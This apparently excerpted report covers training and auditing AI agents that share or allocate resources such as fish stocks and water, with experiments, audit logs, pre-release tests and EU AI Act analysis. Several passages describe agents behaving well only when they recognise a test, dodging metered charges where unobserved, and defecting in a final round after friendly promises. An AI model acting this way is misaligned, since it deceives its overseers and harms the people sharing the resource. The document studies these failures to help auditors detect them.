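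Other work trains models on resources that users occupy and then release. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) uses a classic computing puzzle in which each diner needs forks that the neighbours also use. The forks resemble server capacity more than fish stocks, because using them does not deplete them.

### Teaching a moral formula by example

A developer can show a model restraint instead of waiting for it to try some. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used it to make a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o. Both maximize

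(1 − κ) × own expected payoff, given what others probably do + κ × own expected payoff if the other player follows the same strategy

The selfish version has κ = 0, and the moral version has κ = 0.5. Each learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move.

Suppose the first player has cooperated. If the second also cooperates, both earn 81. If the second defects, it earns 90 and the first earns 34. A selfish player defects to get the extra 9. A player who imagines both following the same rule, with an equal chance of being first or second, expects 81 from cooperating and (90 + 34)/2 = 62 from defecting. At a κ of 0.5, that difference of 19 easily outweighs the extra 9.

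The table shows how often each version cooperated, compared with people in an earlier experiment. The last row comes from a game that was not in the training examples.

| Decision | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
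| Return money to someone who trusted you with it | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

The original model cooperated more than the moral version, but the payoffs had little effect on its choices, while they did affect the moral version's. In one variant, two cooperators earned 45 each, while a player who exploited a cooperator earned 90 and left the other with 10. Exploitation had the higher average, 50, so someone choosing a rule for both players should prefer it. The moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time in that variant, but always did in the five others, where cooperation had the higher average.

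The trained models only roughly matched their targets. The selfish version always cooperated as first player, although cooperating was a losing move given its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the models' choices at 0.41 instead of 0.5 for the moral version, and 0.17 instead of 0 for the selfish one. Still, training on a few hundred examples changed the models more systematically than describing the same two characters in the prompt, which left both highly cooperative and fairly insensitive to payoffs.

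A pricing test raises doubts about what the moral version had learned. Two firms repeatedly set prices, and both earn more if both charge a lot. A firm that asks what would happen if the other did the same should therefore lean towards high prices. The moral version instead charged the least, and when the prompt emphasized competition, it went below the normal competitive price. Low prices are good for customers, but the formula counts only the two firms. The model may have picked up a general idea of decent behaviour along with, or instead of, the formula.

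The original GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the games, set prices close to monopoly levels when the prompt encouraged collusion. The same joint restraint that preserves a lake's fish is a cartel when competing shops practice it. An agent therefore has to learn when joint restraint is appropriate, and training on fishing games alone won't teach it that.

Training on moral reasoning might generalize further. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model both for its choices in moral dilemmas and for reasoning in line with a chosen ethical theory. Its choices in dilemmas it had not seen moved towards the theory it was trained on, whether utilitarian or duty-based. They point out that earlier studies had tested moral training only on games similar to the training games. However, their own test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, and none requires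 managing a stock over time.

### From games to real resources

A real fishery or computing service differs from these games in ways that matter for training. It may have far more users, nobody knows its exact yield, and damage can take years to appear.

**Many users.** The language models trained in groups of two to seven. In a large group, each agent bears almost none of the damage it causes and can barely detect its effect on the total. A developer can get around both problems by charging the agent directly for the loss to others. With n fishers, an extra ton costs the others 2 − 2/n tons. If training subtracts that from the agent's reward, the extra ton scores

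(1 − 2/n) − (2 − 2/n) = −1

This equals the group's loss at any group size. It also depends only on the agent's own catch, so the other fishers' choices don't obscure it. The charge is 1.6 tons with five fishers and nearly 2 tons in a very large group. But the developer has to know how the stock regrows to set the right charge.

**Unknown yield.** An agent that trains on a single lake can learn to take 10 tons a month instead of learning to leave enough fish for the stock to regrow. If the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 instead of 2, five such agents cut a full lake from 100 tons to 75, then to 37.5, and empty it in the third month. They could have kept the lake full by taking 6.7 tons each.

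Fixed habits of this kind are common. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players contribute to a fund over ten rounds, and if the fund falls short, a catastrophe may destroy what they have left. Four of the five commercial models tested gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, and so nothing to gain by contributing. Several could work out which action had the higher payoff, but this hardly changed what they did.

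During training, the developer should vary the growth rate, the capacity and the error in the reported stock from one run to the next, so that no fixed catch works every time, and then test the agent on values outside the range it trained on. These steps make it less likely that an agent that harvests sustainably has just memorized a number, but they can't prepare it for a kind of change that nobody thought to simulate.

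**Delayed damage.** Piche and colleagues used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96 per round. At 0.96, a reward or loss 100 steps away counts for less than 2% of its full weight. An agent that decides every hour how much water to pump takes 100 steps in about four days, but a falling water table may take a year to cause trouble. For a loss one year away to keep 95% of its weight, the hourly factor would have to be about 0.999994, and the training runs would have to last long enough for the loss to occur.

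Rewarding the agent immediately for what it leaves behind is more practical. The inequality signal in the apple game worked because it came without delay, and agents in von der Osten and colleagues' simulations preserved the resource when their reward depended partly on its state. On the lake, the reward should count the remaining fish only up to 50 tons, the amount needed to refill it. Someone other than the agent or its operator must supply the stock figure, because rewarding a high figure also rewards inflating it.

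The right reward also depends on the agent's role. An allocator sets everyone's catch, so greedy users can't exploit its concern for the total. It can be rewarded for the group's total catch and the remaining stock, as long as a separate rule decides each user's share. Koster et al. and Oin et al. both trained allocators rather than users. A company that runs a fleet of identical agents can train them on universalization.

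In training, the developer should reward a user's agent for its user's own catch, minus the charge for anything above the agreed limit. Unlike a reward summed across all agents, this keeps the agent loyal to its user within the rules. Before release, the developer should also test the agent in groups with differently trained agents. *Social Priors* (2026) tests such groups in GovSim's fishery by placing one agent with prosocial or antisocial training among four copies of a reference model.

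If the simulated meter sometimes fails during training, the agent can learn to avoid the charge instead of avoiding overuse. It would then take more wherever it expects nobody to measure its use.

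## Auditing an agent that uses or allocates a shared resource

Training can't guarantee that an agent will limit its use of a shared resource, so someone has to check what it does. An auditor who only compares each fisher's catch with the limit will notice one who takes 14 tons when the limit is 10, but will miss a group that empties the lake while every member stays within the limit. This can happen because the stock depends on the total catch and on what happened in earlier months.

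### Six months of harmless catches

Suppose an AI allocator runs the lake under a rule that looks sensible. Each fisher may take 10 tons a month, and the allocator may allow one or two tons more to anyone with a good reason. This invented log covers six months, in tons:

| Month | Stock at start | A | B | C | D | E | Total catch | Sustainable yield | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
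| 1 | 100 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 98 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 49 | 47 |
| 3 | 94 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 49 | 47 | 45 |
| 4 | 90 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 45 | 39 |
| 5 | 78 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 39 | 27 |
| 6 | 54 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 27 | 3 |

No catch was above 12 tons, and the allocator recorded a reason for each of the seven above 10. It also recorded that E got only 6 tons in month 3 because his meter had shown 14 tons the month before. An inspector who checked the 30 catches one by one would pass them all. But the last month's fishing left 3 tons in the lake, which collapses below 5. The fishers took 304 tons over the six months, and a full lake could have supplied 300 in that time and stayed full.

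An auditor who follows the totals sees the problem in the first month. The lake can never replace more than 50 tons a month, so a catch of 51 is too much whatever the stock is, and the auditor can see this from the meters alone. The auditor should also compare the stock left after fishing with the 50 tons needed to refill the lake. The shortfall is 1 ton, then 3, 5, 11, 23 and 47. A survey that is off by 5% could easily miss the first two or three of these, so it is better to track both figures.

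The longer a group waits to correct overfishing, the more it has to cut its catch. At the start of month 3, the group could have refilled the lake by catching 44 tons instead of 50. By month 6, it could have caught only 4 tons if the lake was to refill. Ending the exceptions would not have been enough, since even 50 tons a month is too much for a lake that isn't full.

A received seven of the eight extra tons, even though the six-month totals are almost equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.03. Each of A's six reasons may be convincing on its own, but the same reason given six months in a row is a pattern. If A's boat belongs to the company that operates the allocator, the problem is more serious than an arithmetic error. Total output can also hide an uneven division of work, as in the cooking game where one trained agent made nearly all the soup.

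E's meter turns out to have been faulty, so the allocator was wrong to withhold 4 tons, which it never gave back. That mistake also delayed the collapse. If E had caught his usual 10 tons in month 3, the lake would have started month 6 with 22 tons instead of 54. An audit based only on the stock would have counted this injustice as good conservation, so audits should separately report the share of reviewed sanctions that turn out to be mistakes.

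The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute for that figure. The detector described earlier flags about 39 users a month, 20 of whom are innocent. If only a quarter of the innocent users appeal, and all of them win, the error rate calculated from appeals will be 13%, when the true rate is 51%. The auditor should review a random sample of all sanctions, including those nobody contested.

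The last measure is recovery, meaning how long the stock takes to return to its target after a sudden loss, and how many people fall below their minimum needs in the meantime. The log includes no outside shock, but it does show how the allocator responded to a falling stock. Between months 4 and 6, the stock fell from 90 tons to 54, while the catch stayed at 51.

An audit also has to last long enough for damage to appear. In the hardest version of the energy reserve experiment, the households bought nearly all their emergency power in the second half of the run, so an audit of the first half would have found little wrong. An audit of an aquifer's use may need to last far longer than six months.

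### Tests before release

An operator shouldn't have to lose a lake to learn that its allocator ignores the stock. In a simulation, the auditor can create the difficult conditions on purpose:

| Test | What the auditor changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed population | Adds other models, and simple programs that always cooperate or always defect | Keep to the limit while enough others do, without exploiting the trusting ones |
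| Greedy newcomer | Adds a user with orders to take as much as possible, after some quiet months | Report or stop the excess, and leave the other users' shares alone |
| Sudden scarcity | Cuts the lake's capacity or growth rate without notice | Reduce the catch that same month, in the order the group agreed |
| False stock reading | Reports 100 tons when the lake holds 80 | Notice when later readings don't fit, and take less until somebody has checked |
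| Reworded instructions | States the same rule in other words, or gives the agent another role | Make nearly the same choices |

The audit needs different versions for a user's agent and an allocator because they can act differently. When a newcomer tries to withdraw from the resource, for example, the user's agent can only report the newcomer, while the allocator can refuse the withdrawal.

A handful of successful runs proves little. If an agent gets through n independent runs without a collapse, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is

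1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent never fails in five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 50 runs the limit drops to about 6%, and it takes about 300 to reach 1%. Many of the experiments on language models and shared resources used five runs per condition, which is enough to detect a model that usually fails but not to show that one that usually succeeds is reliable. The runs also have to differ from one another, unlike the five identical ones that several of Borah's models played.

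### One river, five ways of putting the question

The check in the last row of the table should involve more than swapping in a few synonyms. In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents speak for six firms that share a snow-fed river. The firms had to choose a water policy for the next 15 years. "Flexible use" let each firm manage and trade water largely as it liked, while "restricted use" set collective limits for the dry season. The agents talked for four rounds under a moderator before stating their final positions. The researchers changed the speakers' roles and what the moderator told them, but kept the river and the firms' land the same.

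| Who spoke, and what they heard | Runs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts, with little guidance | 3 | Flexible |
| Company experts, warned of low flow, crop losses and higher pumping costs | 2 | Flexible |
| Company experts, told of a possible tragedy of the commons | 1 | Flexible |
| Landowners who care about the land in the long term | 1 | Restricted |
| Landowners who want quick returns and a way out | 1 | Flexible |

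Every decision was unanimous. The warnings made the discussion more serious, but the agents treated drought as something each firm could manage by trading water, storing it or switching crops. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several agents replied that water prices would discourage overuse.

That reply isn't foolish. The experiment ended with the choice and didn't simulate the river afterward, so it can't show which policy would have lasted. The one result that differed comes from a single run with a single family of models. It is also partly built in, because instructions to care about the distant future already contain most of the argument for restraint. An auditor can still learn from the study that a role can outweigh a good deal of information about the resource. The auditor therefore also has to test the operator's description of the agent's job, and test it again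 after every rewrite.

Changes in style may matter less. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) gave models the instructions for six economic games in both a formal and a conversational style. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for selfish play, the style changed the result by only 0.007. But a single word was enough to change the strategies in Willis and colleagues' simulation, so a test should vary loaded words, roles and time horizons as well as style.

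### Checking actions against reasons and messages

An auditor can't tell from a record of catches whether an agent is trying to preserve the lake's fish or waiting until the last month to overfish. *M3-BENCH*, by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), scores players' actions, the reasons they give for each move, and the messages they send. It tests 11 language models and 50 people in 24 games. The models' opponents include other models and fixed programs, such as one that always defects.

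One of the games works like a fishery. Four players harvest for 12 rounds from a stock that starts at 40 units and can grow to 60. Its growth formula limits regrowth to 4.5 units a round, but each player may take up to 10. The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 91 out of 100 for its actions there and 93 for its reasons, but only 73 for its messages. People scored 79, 77 and 76. They played worse, but their reasons and messages were a better guide to their actions. Xie and colleagues find the same gap in other reasoning models, which plan well but communicate much less of their plans.

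The most useful example for an auditor is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1. Both knew which round was the last. These are Kimi's scores, from 0 to 100:

| Rounds | Cooperative action | Concern for others in its reasons | Self-interest in its reasons | Friendly tone | Firmness of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
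| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its earlier actions gave no warning and its tone gave little, but by the middle rounds it was writing more about its own gain and making vaguer promises. After round 9, someone who had read only its actions would have called it highly cooperative. The researchers suggest hiding the end date from deployed agents like this. In some test runs, however, an auditor should announce the end to see what the agent does when nobody can respond.

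This is a single episode, which the researchers picked to illustrate the method. The reasons and messages were scored by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the 11 contestants. Its scores agreed well with those of three human raters on 200 episodes. A harder problem, which Xie and colleagues accept, is that the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its choice, so friendly reasons are weak evidence of good behaviour. A mismatch between what an agent says and what it does is still worth investigating, because an agent that promises to take 10 tons and takes 12 has broken its promise, whatever its actual reasons were.

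### Do games predict behaviour in real work?

All these tests rely on the assumption that an agent manages a real shared resource roughly as it would manage one in a game. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of that assumption with 41 downloadable open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Each model first played the six games. In the commons game, ten players share 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave is tripled and split equally among all ten. Taking one more token gives a player 1 token but reduces their share of the split by 0.3, so a selfish player takes all 10. If everyone does this, each ends up with 10 tokens. The best outcome for the group is 30 each, when nobody takes any. Only 0.5% of play came near that optimum, which is a demanding standard because it requires taking almost nothing. Some of the larger models took four or five tokens each, which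 leaves everyone with about 20.

The same models then worked in four teams of two or three agents. Each team analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report, and paid for every word it read or wrote from a shared budget of $0.50 to $10. The researchers ran 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, about five times each. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

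The table shows how much each score changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the model's size and its results on three ability tests.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more from the commons | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Takes more from the commons when others can fine it | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
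| Draws more from a shared pool to do its part of a joint task | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Makes more effort when the weakest member sets the result | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Gives more to its group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Gives more to prevent a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

All but the +0.043 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the games predict performance, which is true in a sense, but an auditor can't equate restraint with good work. Models that took more from the commons wrote reports that were less accurate but of much higher quality. Models that gave more to their group finished less of the work. Only in the joint-task game do the results run in the same direction on all three scores, with models that used more of the shared pool doing worse.

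The two largest effects need careful interpretation. They have opposite signs, although both measure how much a model takes from the same kind of pool, so a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games should score only 0.131 higher on quality, far less than either effect alone suggests. The effects shrank to +0.418 and −0.261 when the researchers estimated the game behaviour separately from the report scores. The printed instructions for the version with fines also give the number of people sharing the pool as eight, when there are ten.

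The study also has a statistical problem, so its results are probably less certain than they look. A model's game scores are the same in all of its reports, so the study compares 41 models rather than 3,473 independent cases, using 11 measures that differ only between models. The main equation has no term for other differences between models that affect the quality of their reports.

Games are still a quick first filter for discarding agents that grab everything. All six take about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for one team project, and about 20 runs give a stable average for a model. Before approving an agent, an operator needs to test it with the operator's own resource, because the shared budget in this study never regrew and the scores measured reports, not whether the budget lasted.

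### When an agent recognises the test

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A test with five fishers and a lake holding exactly 100 tons of fish is easy to recognise because researchers have published the scenario along with the right answer.

Suppose 20 of 100 agents would overfish in real use, and a test catches nine out of ten of them. The 80 honest agents all pass, along with two overfishers, so about 2% of the agents that pass are overfishers. If the overfishers recognise half of the tests and behave well in those, 11 of them pass and the figure rises to 12%. If they recognise every test, it is 20%, the same as without testing. Repeating the test doesn't help if they recognise it by the same clue each time.

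A failed test is usually informative, but less so if the agent overfished because it thought the lake was part of a game and nobody would go hungry. A pass is stronger evidence when the test resembles the job. The auditor can build scenarios from the operator's own records, including their unusual values, gaps and late readings. The agent can then run alongside the existing system for a season, receiving live data and proposing allocations that nobody carries out. This trial doesn't show how users would respond to the agent's decisions, so the first real use should cover a small part of the resource. If the agent takes more there than it did in the tests, the auditor has found a difference that more tests of the same kind would have missed.

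### Monitoring in use

Once the agent is at work, the auditor can check the catch records against an independent measurement of the stock. If the lake starts a month with 90 tons and the log shows a catch of 51, the remaining 39 should double to 78. If an independent survey finds 70, either someone took 4 tons that are not in the log, or the fish multiplied by about 1.8 instead of 2, or the survey is wrong. All three matter, and the allocator should plan for the lower figure until somebody finds out which it is.

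The log should let an outsider reconstruct each decision. M3-BENCH records what the agent could see, what it wrote to others, what it did, the reason it gave and what happened next. A real allocator's log also needs the source of each stock reading, the versions of the model and the rule, and the name of anyone who overrode a decision. The operator should not be able to edit the log afterwards. If the agent runs a program it wrote earlier, as in Willis and colleagues' simulation, the auditor can also read that program.

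Appeals protect users and also give auditors data. E's complaint about his meter would have led the auditor to the faulty reading, and perhaps to other meters of the same make. But people who don't know that an AI cut their share, or why, have no reason to complain, so the allocator should send the reason and the reading with every cut.

Auditing can't stop a bad withdrawal while it is happening, so an ordinary program outside the model has to control the pump or gate and refuse anything above a cap. The agent then can't get more water than the cap allows, even if it argues, misreads the stock or believes a false emergency. In the invented log, capping the total at 50 tons a month would have blocked one ton in each of five months and kept the lake full. If the stock drops for some other reason, the cap has to be lowered too.

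### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but in most cases it probably doesn't include an AI that divides a city's water.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the category with two conditions. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which rules out systems that only inform, organise or optimise. The user must also be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

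| | Probably high-risk, if a critical organisation uses it | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A sensor that monitors pressure in the pipes; a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | – |
| Electricity | A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts of demand for optimising the grid; forecasts of imbalances every 15 minutes |

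The Commission accepts that bad imbalance forecasts can affect grid stability, but leaves them out of the category because the link to harm is indirect. By the same reasoning, an AI that allocates water or power would fall outside the category unless it also prevented physical damage, for instance by cutting demand before a line overloads. The water entries cover drinking water and waste water, so an AI that divides irrigation water among farmers seems to fall outside too. Another category, which covers public authorities' decisions to grant or withdraw essential services, might cover some household rationing.

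Draining the lake would therefore probably not breach any high-risk duty under the AI Act. The high-risk category is about failures such as burst pipes and blackouts, but an allocator can exhaust an aquifer or leave one group of users without enough water without any equipment failing. Water law and energy law may cover some of that harm, but the absence of high-risk duties under the Act doesn't mean that an operator's allocator needs no audit.

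The duties for high-risk systems have not started. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties themselves are unchanged. The guidelines are still a non-binding draft, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), so the boundary could still move.

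Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a water company uses a chatbot to hear E's complaint about his meter, it must tell him he is talking to a machine.
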